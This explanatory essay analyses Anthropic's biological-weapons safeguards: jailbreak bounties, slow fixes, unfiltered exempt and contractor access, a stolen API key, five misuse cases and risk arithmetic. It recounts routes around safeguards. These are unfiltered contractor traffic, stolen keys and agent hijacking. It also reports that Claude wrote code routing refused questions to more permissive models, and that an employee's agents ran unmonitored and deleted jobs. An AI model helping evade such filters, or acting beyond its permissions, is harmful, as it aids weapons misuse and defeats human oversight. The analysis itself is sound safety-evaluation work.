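The total also doesn't show who gets the answers. If Anthropic is right that novices need dozens of answers over weeks or months, 49 leaked answers scattered among hundreds of people would help none of them much. But one person with an unfiltered account could collect all 120.

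### How hard the filters are to break

Anthropic's February case relies on how hard people find it to break the filters, and gives no failure rate that could be used for *f*. A single rate might also mislead, because the share of requests that get past the filter may range from almost none for someone without a jailbreak to almost all for someone with a good universal jailbreak.

Much of the evidence comes from a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement, get free access to a model, and try to extract informative answers to eight harmful biological questions. An automated system judges whether they have succeeded. Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. It also runs a separate bounty before making significant changes to the filters. The top reward has risen from $26,000 to $45,000.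 Anthropic calculated that the original amount would pay $520 an hour to a skilled person who needed about 50 hours.

The hackers and outside testers found only a limited number of flaws. That is reassuring if the hackers are about as good as the attackers Anthropic worries about. There is some doubt about that, because the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, according to thezvi's reading of the August report. thezvi also doubts that the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. If one team regularly finds jailbreaks that the bounty misses, a month with few bounty reports is partly a result of who was looking.

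Earlier test results had looked stronger. Before the filters went into use, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unfiltered model's across most of the questions. In the later public challenge, only four people got through all eight questions. Even someone who had already answered seven needed at least three more hours for the last. But in its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic warned that the filters in its products might be easier to beat than the ones in these tests. The product filters were smaller models, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer innocent requests. It also noted that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and nobody can be sure that an attacker would need answers to the hard ones.

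Anthropic bases its claim that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse partly on the public challenge. The successful answers there scored lower than an unfiltered model's on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other. But the testers had little reason to do better, because they moved on to the next question as soon as they reached the pass mark, as Anthropic acknowledged. Most of the average scores are therefore just above that mark. An attacker who wanted a complete answer would keep going. Anthropic also cites a separate internal trial of one jailbreak, which also suggested that jailbreaking makes answers worse.

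### The forecast and the slow fixes

Anthropic forecast in May 2025 that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. The risk depends heavily on how those days are spread out. An attacker would keep losing access if they were scattered, but 73 days in a row would provide more than ten weeks of steady help, which is roughly what Anthropic thinks a novice needs.

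The length of each stretch depends on how fast Anthropic fixes a jailbreak once it is public. If five came out in a year and each worked for a week, a working jailbreak would be available for 35 days, about one day in ten. If each worked for three weeks, the total would be 105 days, well outside the forecast, and each stretch would also be long enough to be useful.

By February 2026, Anthropic still knew of no such jailbreak, which was far better than it had forecast. But it admitted that fixing the jailbreaks it learned of privately, through the bounty and outside testers, had taken longer than it hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. Anthropic had originally planned to make simple repairs in one to ten days and to allow weeks or months for flaws that needed a new kind of defence. It didn't say how long the repairs took.

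The forecast covered only public jailbreaks, so the slow repairs don't contradict it. But they make it harder to trust in future, because Anthropic would have to repair a public jailbreak with the same staff and methods. Anthropic had also said that it would very likely notice and consider costly remedies if jailbreaks became more common than expected. To notice, it relies partly on contractors who search criminal forums and other private spaces. They had found no universal jailbreaks there, but Anthropic conceded that it couldn't easily tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right places.

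In 2025, Anthropic planned to look for what the filters missed by running slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations after they had ended. By February it had "de-emphasized" this because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. It therefore relied more on the filters themselves and on people outside the company who chose to report flaws.

### Users without filters

All of this testing concerns traffic that the filters see. Several groups use Claude without them, some because Anthropic decided they should.

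| Group | Number of people | Who vets them | Listed in February's chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic reviews the company and limits access to staff who need it | Yes |
| Other exempted users | A few hundred | Anthropic, by hand | Yes |
| Government product | No fixed limit | The US government, through security clearances | Yes |
| Users of Anthropic's weaker models | The general public | Nobody | Yes, with a separate argument that these models add little risk |
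| Contractors on human-feedback platforms, until April 2026 | About 50,000 | Outside vendors | No |

Anthropic has tightened its rules for exemptions. Until 19 November 2025, an exemption for a large organisation covered everyone in it. Since then, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees who can show a need. In November 2025 it also began asking whether an organisation's work, or its planned use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

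The government product runs only on isolated networks for secret and top secret work. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. They go through substantial vetting to get a clearance, and the vetting continues afterwards. But a rating that covers this product relies on checks that Anthropic doesn't carry out and can't easily inspect.

Attackers could also get around the safeguards by stealing an exempted customer's API key (the credential that lets a program use a model). Anthropic watches for leaks of these keys, and thought it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption. Criminals do steal API keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes hackers who took AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of them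 for about three weeks. They used it for further break-ins and had no interest in biology, but three weeks' use of an exempted customer's key would be a serious gap in the safeguards.

Someone could also hijack an exempted customer's AI agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a weapon this way. Its main argument, according to ai.rud.is, is that if hijacking worked reliably, people would already be doing it on a large scale to get free use of the models, and no significant operation of that kind has come to light. That is decent evidence against a cheap, general method, but weaker evidence against an attack by someone who studies one laboratory for months and only has to succeed there.

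In February, Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time. Each exemption moves some use from the filtered part of the formula to the unfiltered part, so the rating increasingly depends on how well Anthropic chooses and monitors exempt customers.

### Eleven months without filters

Developers pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic hires most of its workers for this through outside vendors, and the work takes place on what it calls human feedback platforms. Anthropic first released a model with blocking classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any of these conversations until April 2026.

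According to The Next Web's account of the August report, about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models, and the great majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic wrote that the screening at many of these vendors could not have kept out "even CB-1 threat actors", the novices the filters were meant to stop. It acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack the model.

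There were more than four times as many contractors as exempted commercial users in February's report, and Anthropic had not vetted any of the contractors itself. The contractors could get unfiltered answers without a jailbreak, stolen weights or an exemption.

The cause was a flag in Anthropic's systems that turned off blocking. It was meant only for internal use, where staff sometimes need to study what a model does without its filters, but traffic from the feedback platforms carried it too. The flag also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have caught. Although Anthropic kept transcripts of the conversations, nothing marked the dangerous ones, so they never reached a reviewer. To find them later, someone had to go back through the raw text.

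### What the later review looked at

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the high-risk transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
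| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review makes large-scale, open misuse look improbable, but it is weaker evidence against misuse by a careful attacker. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous material, so someone who took the job to get it would have looked like a diligent employee, and their transcripts would have gone into the group that staff only sampled. If five of those 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Sonnet 5 also screened what people asked, so a patient attacker whose questions each looked harmless might not have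 appeared among the 1,197.

Someone could also get months of help from hundreds of short conversations, so the shortness of the conversations is less reassuring than it sounds. The figures work out to an average of about 2,700 exchanges per person. A review can rule out such prolonged help only by grouping each worker's conversations and checking whether anyone kept returning to the same subject.

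### The stolen key

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic alerted the company to another failure on the feedback platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key, and were using models unrelated to their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview, again without blocking classifiers.

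Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't get any model weights or customer data. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the contractors are unlikely to have been working on biological weapons, and would worry much more that they were collecting answers to train a copy of the model.

For two weeks, a handful of contractors could use the model without the usual access limits or filters. This gap involved far fewer people than the larger one, but the model was much stronger, and Anthropic's April rating for known weapons relied heavily on the safeguards around it. Anthropic responded quickly, but it learned of the problem from an outsider rather than from its own monitoring.

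### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic says that the gap very probably did no harm, but it raised its risk rating for February because of the gap. These positions are compatible, because in February there was a real chance that one of 50,000 loosely vetted people would use an unfiltered model to work on a weapon. If nobody did, Anthropic was lucky, and a risk rating shouldn't be lower because of luck that the developer didn't know it was relying on.

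Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That possibility probably matters more than the gap itself. Anthropic had closed the gap by the August report, and if the open gap had been the only reason for "low", the current rating could have returned to "very low", but it stayed at "low". Stronger models may be part of the reason, but less trust in the claim that the filters run everywhere would also help explain it.

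Other failures in the August report support the more pessimistic view. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Separately, an employee's agents ran without permission checks or monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs. Neither failure involved biology, but in both, as with the contractors, a control existed and Anthropic believed it was working.

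thezvi draws a practical conclusion: if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them and never needed a jailbreak. Anthropic had spent most of its effort on making the filters hard to get through.

### Three checks that would have caught it

**An inventory of every route to the model.** Anthropic said in February that it periodically inventoried its deployed models across different "surfaces", meaning the products and platforms through which people reach them. It evidently didn't count the feedback platforms as a surface. People who list surfaces from memory, or from a product catalogue, tend to leave out whatever they don't think of as a product. It is safer to start from the servers, because every answer uses computing power that somebody has to account for. A company can list everything that drew on its models in a given month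 and check whether the filters were on for each item. The feedback platforms would have been hard to overlook on such a list, because they produced 133 million exchanges.

Developers can check coverage by sending test prompts through each route to the model. Anthropic already did this well on three routes. It regularly sent identical sets of prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the filters blocked the same ones on each. But it didn't include the feedback platforms. A single test prompt there, on any day in those eleven months, would have been answered when it should have been blocked. The test has to go through an ordinary contractor's account with its usual settings, because an engineer's account might not carry the flag that caused the problem.

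*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's analysis of the August disclosures, argues that logging should stay on even if blocking is turned off. It suggests having a separate service record each request and its settings before it reaches the model, so that a program can later compare the records going in with those coming out. Here the comparison would have been simple, because millions of requests were answered and none had a classifier's verdict attached.

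Even without new tools, the absence of flags could have revealed the problem. Red-teamers on these platforms were trying to get harmful answers, and the later screening marked hundreds of their transcripts as high risk. A working classifier would have flagged many of them. Someone who knew roughly how many flags to expect from each platform would have noticed eleven months with none and investigated. Because a broken filter and a filter with nothing to catch both produce no flags, the same analysis recommends feeding known violations into a filter at regular intervals.

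An inventory goes out of date whenever a team sets up something new, test prompts show only that the filter catches those prompts, and logs help only if someone reads them. But all three checks are cheap compared with paying skilled people to hunt for jailbreaks, and the results are easy to publish. A developer could list every route, the date of its last test and whether the filter passed, without telling attackers anything they could use.

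Anthropic has since begun making such changes, although mainly in response to incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of how staff use AI agents, and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic was still building these controls when it wrote the document. They are meant to prevent the same sort of mistake as the contractor gap.

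### The biological cases of September 2026

In September, Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had shared evidence like this before. It left out names, countries and most technical details.

| Case | What the user was doing | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeking a grant to give a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous properties | Blocked the requests; the platform sent refused questions to a competitor's model |
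| 2 | Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Writing a grant application about how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| 4 | Building a collection of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | Mostly let it through |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through |

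In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application in May 2026. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and the authorities.

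Anthropic later said it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified, the Associated Press (2026) reported. But in this case the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through other companies. Claude wrote much of the code that passed sensitive questions to more permissive models, because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. It also helped edit the results of the virus research. A filter that looks for dangerous biology would not be expected to stop either kind of request.

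The second case tests Anthropic's claim that its weaker models add little risk. Filters on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which don't have those filters, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic worries most about this kind of sustained help, yet it leaves these models largely unguarded. It judged the help to be mainly "clerical" and much less than a stronger model would have given. That may be right, but the tasks it counts as clerical include coming up with studies and designing them, which most scientists would call research.

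The third case shows how much a stronger model can do when the filters don't block it. Claude Opus 5 drafted the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The customer used a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated people from one account, so Anthropic couldn't accurately count its users.

These cases can't be used to estimate *f*. Anthropic investigated the first one because a classifier fired, and if the classifier had missed the request, there might have been no case to publish. Anthropic also chose the five cases as notable examples. The people in them were working scientists, several with state support, while the rating for known weapons is about novices and small groups with modest resources. The cases are therefore more relevant to novel weapons, for which Anthropic had no targeted filters in February.

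### Why Anthropic couldn't establish intent

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Knowing which mutations help bird flu infect mammals could give early warning of a pandemic or help someone start one. Toxin research often does have a harmless purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from the toxic components of snake venom. The researcher in the fourth case was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, among other medicines, but the same collection could also have produced paralysing agents.

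Concealment is a poor guide as well. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which a scientist in a blocked country might do just to use a better tool. In the fifth case, the researcher also told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That looks more suspicious, but the researcher could have been protecting unpublished work.

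Even researchers may not know what their work is for. Thousands of scientists worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Reading every message from one of them wouldn't have revealed the programme's purpose. Anthropic thinks that people who openly state a harmful aim tend to be less sophisticated, so a filter that relies on stated aims will mostly catch the attackers least likely to succeed.

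In a broader search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Such use is therefore common enough to appear in a month's records, but the search doesn't indicate how often individuals or small groups try to get help with a known weapon.

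Anthropic concluded that classifiers aren't enough on their own in areas like these. It wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through programmes for vetted users, and to judge requests partly by the account and institution they come from. That would put more people in the exempted groups, so the quality of the vetting would matter even more.

Anthropic is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can look for patterns across many requests. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their conversations, and the platform in the first case used such a service to hide what its users were asking. ai.rud.is expects some heavily regulated customers to object to the change, but notes that looking at requests over time was the only way Anthropic caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys. Anthropic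 expects a weapons project to take months, so 30 days of data would cover only part of one.

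## Putting numbers on the remaining risk

A developer can know how much its models help an attacker and how often its safeguards fail, and still have little idea how large the risk is. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. Risk analysts usually estimate each quantity separately and multiply them. In February, Anthropic cited a calculation of this kind as evidence that AI could make attacks more likely, but it didn't publish one for its own models.

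### The terms of the model

| Term | Meaning | Where a value can come from | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | People or groups who might want to carry out such an attack | Counts of trained people or of known extremist groups | 200 |
| *t* | Chance that each one tries in a given year | Past plots, expert judgement | 5% |
| *s*₀ | Chance that an attempt produces a working weapon without AI | Past attempts, control groups in laboratory trials | 0.1% |
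| *s*₁ | The same chance with a model that has no safeguards | Uplift trials | 0.5% |
| *j* | Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | Jailbreak testing, checks on coverage | 10% |
| *r* | Chance that the attackers release the weapon and it causes a catastrophe | Past attacks and accidents, disease modelling | 20% |
| *H* | Harm if that happens | Past pandemics | 1 million deaths |

> Yearly chance of a catastrophe = *N* × *t* × [*s*₀ + *j* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)] × *r*

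The part in square brackets is the average chance of success. Every attacker has at least the chance they would have had without AI, and those who get past the safeguards gain the extra chance that AI provides. (The formula really gives the expected number of catastrophes per year, but for numbers this small that is almost the same as the chance of one.)

In the example, 200 potential attackers make ten attempts a year. Without AI, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10 × 0.1% × 20%, or 1 in 500. A model with no safeguards raises it to 1 in 100, and safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten lower it to about 1 in 360. The model with safeguards therefore adds 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250, to the yearly risk. A phrase like "very low but not negligible" would have to describe this added risk. If a catastrophe kills a million people, the added risk amounts to 800 expected deaths a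 year.

The share *j* is a share of attackers, so a developer can't set it to the percentage of harmful requests that its filter misses. It depends on how many answers each attacker needs and on who the attackers are. For example, an attacker working as a contractor would have had no filter to get past during the eleven months that The Next Web describes.

Developers put most of their effort into *s*₁ and *j* because their own tests can measure those terms. The number of attackers and their willingness to try matter just as much, since doubling either one doubles the result, but no test of a model can measure them.

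### Righetti's model of lone attackers

The calculation that Anthropic cited comes from GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which estimates the chance that a "lone wolf" would cause an epidemic. A lone wolf here is an individual, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

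Righetti compared the present with a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. In that future, a randomised trial has found that AI enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a complex virus, and a panel of experts has judged attack plans written with AI to be "satisfactory". Righetti's central estimates for the main inputs are below.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
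|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get through without being stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

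Righetti labels the fourth row as the share who would be caught or stopped. The published results fit better if the row is the share who get through. The label would also mean that trained biologists are twice as likely as everyone else to get caught, which would be strange.

The middle column shows how the multiplication works. Of 20 million graduates, 1% could make a virus and a third of those would get through, which leaves 66,000 people. If 0.03 per million of them try in a given year, one succeeds about every 500 years. With AI, the number of people able to succeed grows to 726,000 and each is twice as likely to try, so one succeeds about every 23 years. Righetti then assumes a 20% chance that a released virus spreads widely, and 2.5 million deaths if it does.

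Central estimates don't show how uncertain the inputs are, so Righetti ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each input from a range. The chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% per year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the difference of 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people identify viruses likely to cause an epidemic, the figure would reach 50,000 deaths.

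The roughly sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either percentage, because both scenarios share most of their uncertain inputs, such as the chance that a virus spreads. If that chance is lower than Righetti thinks, it is lower both with and without AI. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI makes no clear difference.

Most of that increase comes from people who aren't specialists. Multiplying the central estimates attributes about 70% of the baseline risk to PhD biologists. With AI, their share falls to less than 20%, and graduates in other fields account for more than 60%. This supports developers' focus on how much their models help people with basic training. It also means the result depends heavily on whether the 10% threshold has been crossed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no such rise with the models of mid-2025, though the trial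 was so small that its margin of error narrowly includes one.

Another part of the increase comes from willingness rather than ability, because Righetti assumes that AI makes non-specialists twice as likely to try. If AI left their willingness unchanged, multiplying the central estimates would give about 0.8% a year instead of 1.4%. (The simulation's middle result with AI is lower, at about 1%.) Nobody can measure willingness directly because so few people have ever tried. The baseline figure for biologists amounts to one attempt every 22 years from all 150,000 of them, which would be hard to distinguish from one every ten years or one every fifty.

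Righetti's estimate covers only lone attackers who use contagious diseases. Larger groups, state programmes and non-contagious agents such as anthrax would need separate models, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI that has crossed these thresholds.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Righetti's 1% a year assumes no further safeguards, so it isn't an estimate of residual risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts about the risk both with and without safeguards. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic caused by people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk*. The institute's own report, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, adds that the chance would fall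 back to about 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and governments made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders and customers.

| Forecast | Event | Baseline | With AI, no added safeguards | With AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% per year | 1.0% | "Significantly lowered" |
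| Righetti's eleven reviewers (medians) | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (medians) | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

According to the institute's figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk without safeguards and 0.1 with them, a reduction of more than 90%. The remaining 0.1 points are an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 1% per decade. In Righetti's model, AI adds about 0.9 points before safeguards. If safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, about 0.09 points remain, which is close to the institute's figure.

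These are rough figures for the whole industry, so they are closer to what Anthropic calls absolute risk than to the risk from Claude alone. The 0.1 is especially uncertain because it is the difference between two rounded medians, 0.3 and 0.4, and the unrounded gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.2. It also depends on DNA screening, which AI developers don't control, so a developer can't take credit for the whole reduction unless governments have acted on screening.

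The two increases also depend on different conditions. The institute's 1.5% applies once AI can match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's o3 had already reached the 94th percentile on virology tests. Righetti's 1% applies once AI passes a much harder test, in which people do the laboratory work. Someone who thinks current models have met the first condition but not the second could reasonably use either figure, depending on what they think virology tests measure.

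Surveys that ask for an overall probability can give much higher numbers. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, or at least about 2% a year for each. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gives a 20% chance over five years for one of them, dangerous capabilities. The survey wasn't specifically about biology, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so its results don't contradict the lower estimates for epidemics, and listing the two in the same table would be misleading.

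### Anthropic's range for novel weapons

In August, Anthropic put numbers on one risk, that from novel weapons. According to thezvi, it gave each threat actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeded, Anthropic put the chance that someone would use or accidentally release the weapon at 5–20% per decade.

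| | Attempt | Success | Use or release | One actor, per decade | Ten actors, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| High end | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic's totals of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 are exactly what ten actors would give. Ten is an inference from the arithmetic, and thezvi asks how many actors Anthropic had in mind. The number of actors matters as much as any of the percentages. With thirty actors, the high end would be about 1 in 17, and with three, about 1 in 170.

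The meaning of the total also depends on whether the chance of success already includes help from AI. If it does, the total is the whole danger from these weapons programmes, and AI is responsible for only part of it. Otherwise, AI adds to the total. thezvi raises a version of this problem by asking whether the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. Until Anthropic separates AI's contribution from the risk that exists without it, readers can't treat 1 in 50 as Claude's contribution or as an upper limit on it.

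The chance of an attempt is the easiest of the three to challenge. thezvi thinks 1–10% is too low for large nations that believe they could succeed, and Anthropic had cited evidence of secret weapons programmes. If just one actor were certain to make an attempt, that actor alone would give a total of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50, with the high end as high as Anthropic's estimate for all ten. Anthropic could reply that most secret programmes probably work on known agents and aren't trying to create something worse than COVID-19. That's plausible, but hard to check because the programmes are secret.

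thezvi also considers 5–20% per decade "crazy low" for use, particularly accidental release, and would put the total above 1 in 50 per decade even without AI.

### Why the average is higher than the middle

When a range is this wide, it matters a lot which single number you choose to represent it. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 in 20,000, another puts it at 1 in 50, and you trust them equally. The average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 100. The lower estimate barely affects this average, which would still be about 1 in 100 if the first expert had said zero.

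With a whole range, analysts often assume a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn on a scale of powers of ten. The true value is then as likely to be ten times above the middle as ten times below it. If Anthropic's totals are the ends of a 90% range of this kind, the calculation goes as follows:

- The median is the square root of 1/20,000 × 1/50, which is 1 in 1,000 per decade.
- The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. A 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation, on a scale of natural logarithms, is ln(400) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.82.
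- The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by *e* to the power of half the squared standard deviation. Here that is *e*^1.66, or about 5.2.
- The mean is therefore about 1 in 190 per decade.

Reporting the median instead of the mean would make the risk look five times smaller. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected damage, because expected damage is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would cause, and the few cases in which the risk is high contribute most of the total. In this example, more than half of the mean comes from the 5% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 50. This also makes the mean unstable, since it depends mostly on the part of the distribution that Anthropic's range leaves out.

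The same problem affects Righetti's results. Righetti calls the 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year expected deaths, but they are the simulation's medians. Their ranges are 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, the averages are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The increase due to AI would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, rather than the 12,000 Righetti reports.

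When forecasters broadly agree, the choice of average makes little difference. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of a major natural pandemic over ten years. Six members gave answers from 10% to 30%. The geometric mean, which for a lognormal distribution gives the median, was 22%, and an ordinary average would have been 23%. A developer whose experts broadly agree can therefore report one figure without misleading anyone. If its experts differ by a factor of 400, it should print the range and say which average it used.

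### Expected damage

The $16 trillion estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States that Anthropic quotes has a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, and includes money values for deaths and illness as well as lost output. Multiplying it by different annual chances of an equally costly event gives:

| Annual chance | Expected cost to the US per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $160 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $16 billion |
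| 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $160 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $16 million |

A developer could call both of the last two chances "very low", and probably 1 in 10,000 as well. But $1.6 billion a year would justify a large programme of safeguards, while $16 million would pay for a few dozen engineers. Anyone using a rating to decide how much to spend on protection needs to know which row it belongs in.

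The uncertainty about cost is small by comparison. Cost estimates for COVID-19 in the United States differ by a factor of about two, while the rows of the table differ by a factor of 10,000. Including other countries would raise the cost figures. Another source in Anthropic's notes estimates lost output worldwide at $13.8 trillion and lost future earnings from disrupted schooling at another $10 trillion to $17 trillion, not counting deaths.

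If a novel weapon did as much damage as COVID-19, the median probability of 1 in 1,000 per decade would give an expected cost of $1.6 billion a year, and the mean of 1 in 190 would give about $8.4 billion. But according to thezvi, Anthropic expects that such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage, which would raise the second figure to at least $84 billion a year. This helps explain why a company might call a risk "low" and still treat it as a top priority.

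A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $16 trillion has the same expected damage as a certain loss of $16 billion, but most people would much prefer the certain loss. A society can absorb a steady cost more easily than a pandemic, so the table probably understates how much it would be worth paying to avoid one.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. An analyst who estimates them separately can easily get the risk wrong, usually by underestimating it.

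One reason is that attackers who can get past the safeguards are likely to be good at everything else too. In the invented example, there were ten attempts a year. On average, the attackers had a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and AI raised their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. In another version of the example, one of the ten attackers is highly skilled and always gets past the safeguards, while the other nine never do. AI raises the skilled attacker's chance of success from 0.64% to 3.2%, and everyone else's from 0.04% to 0.2%. The averages are the same as before, but the remaining risk from AI is about 1 in 195 per year, compared with the 1 in 1,250 found by multiplying the averages.

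The solution is to divide attackers into groups and do the calculation for each group, as Righetti did with biologists, graduates and everyone else. A developer could do the same with its safeguards by estimating *j* separately for novices, trained scientists and people with access to an exempted account.

The number of attempted attacks also depends on the chance of success. Righetti notes that biological attacks are usually thought to be rare because they are technically difficult, so few people attempt them. If AI makes them easier, more people may try. An AI model that made success five times as likely and attempts twice as common would raise the risk tenfold, but a calculation that kept the number of attempts, *t*, at its historical level would show only a fivefold increase. Safeguards could have the opposite effect and discourage some people from trying, and a calculation with a fixed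 *t* would leave out that benefit too.

The same issue affects Anthropic's range for novel weapons. The range runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 only if all three inputs are at their low ends together or at their high ends together. If the inputs are independent and each has a 90% lognormal range, they are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. With ten actors, the 90% range for the total would then narrow to between about 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 170, with a mean of about 1 in 560. If whatever makes one input high also makes the others high, the full range applies and the mean is 1 in 190. A capable AI model could link the inputs this way, since it would make attempts more likely to succeed and more attractive. The two means differ by a factor of about three solely because of the assumption about whether the inputs are linked, which a developer could easily forget to mention.

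### Guessed inputs and false precision

Critics of these models point out that some inputs are little better than guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, but also said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton was talking about AI in general, where there is no agreed list of steps. Biological attacks are a narrower subject, with some past cases to study. Even so, analysts using similar models on similar subjects have reached vastly different conclusions. Righetti cites two researchers who disagreed this way about nuclear terrorism and two others who did so about laboratory accidents.

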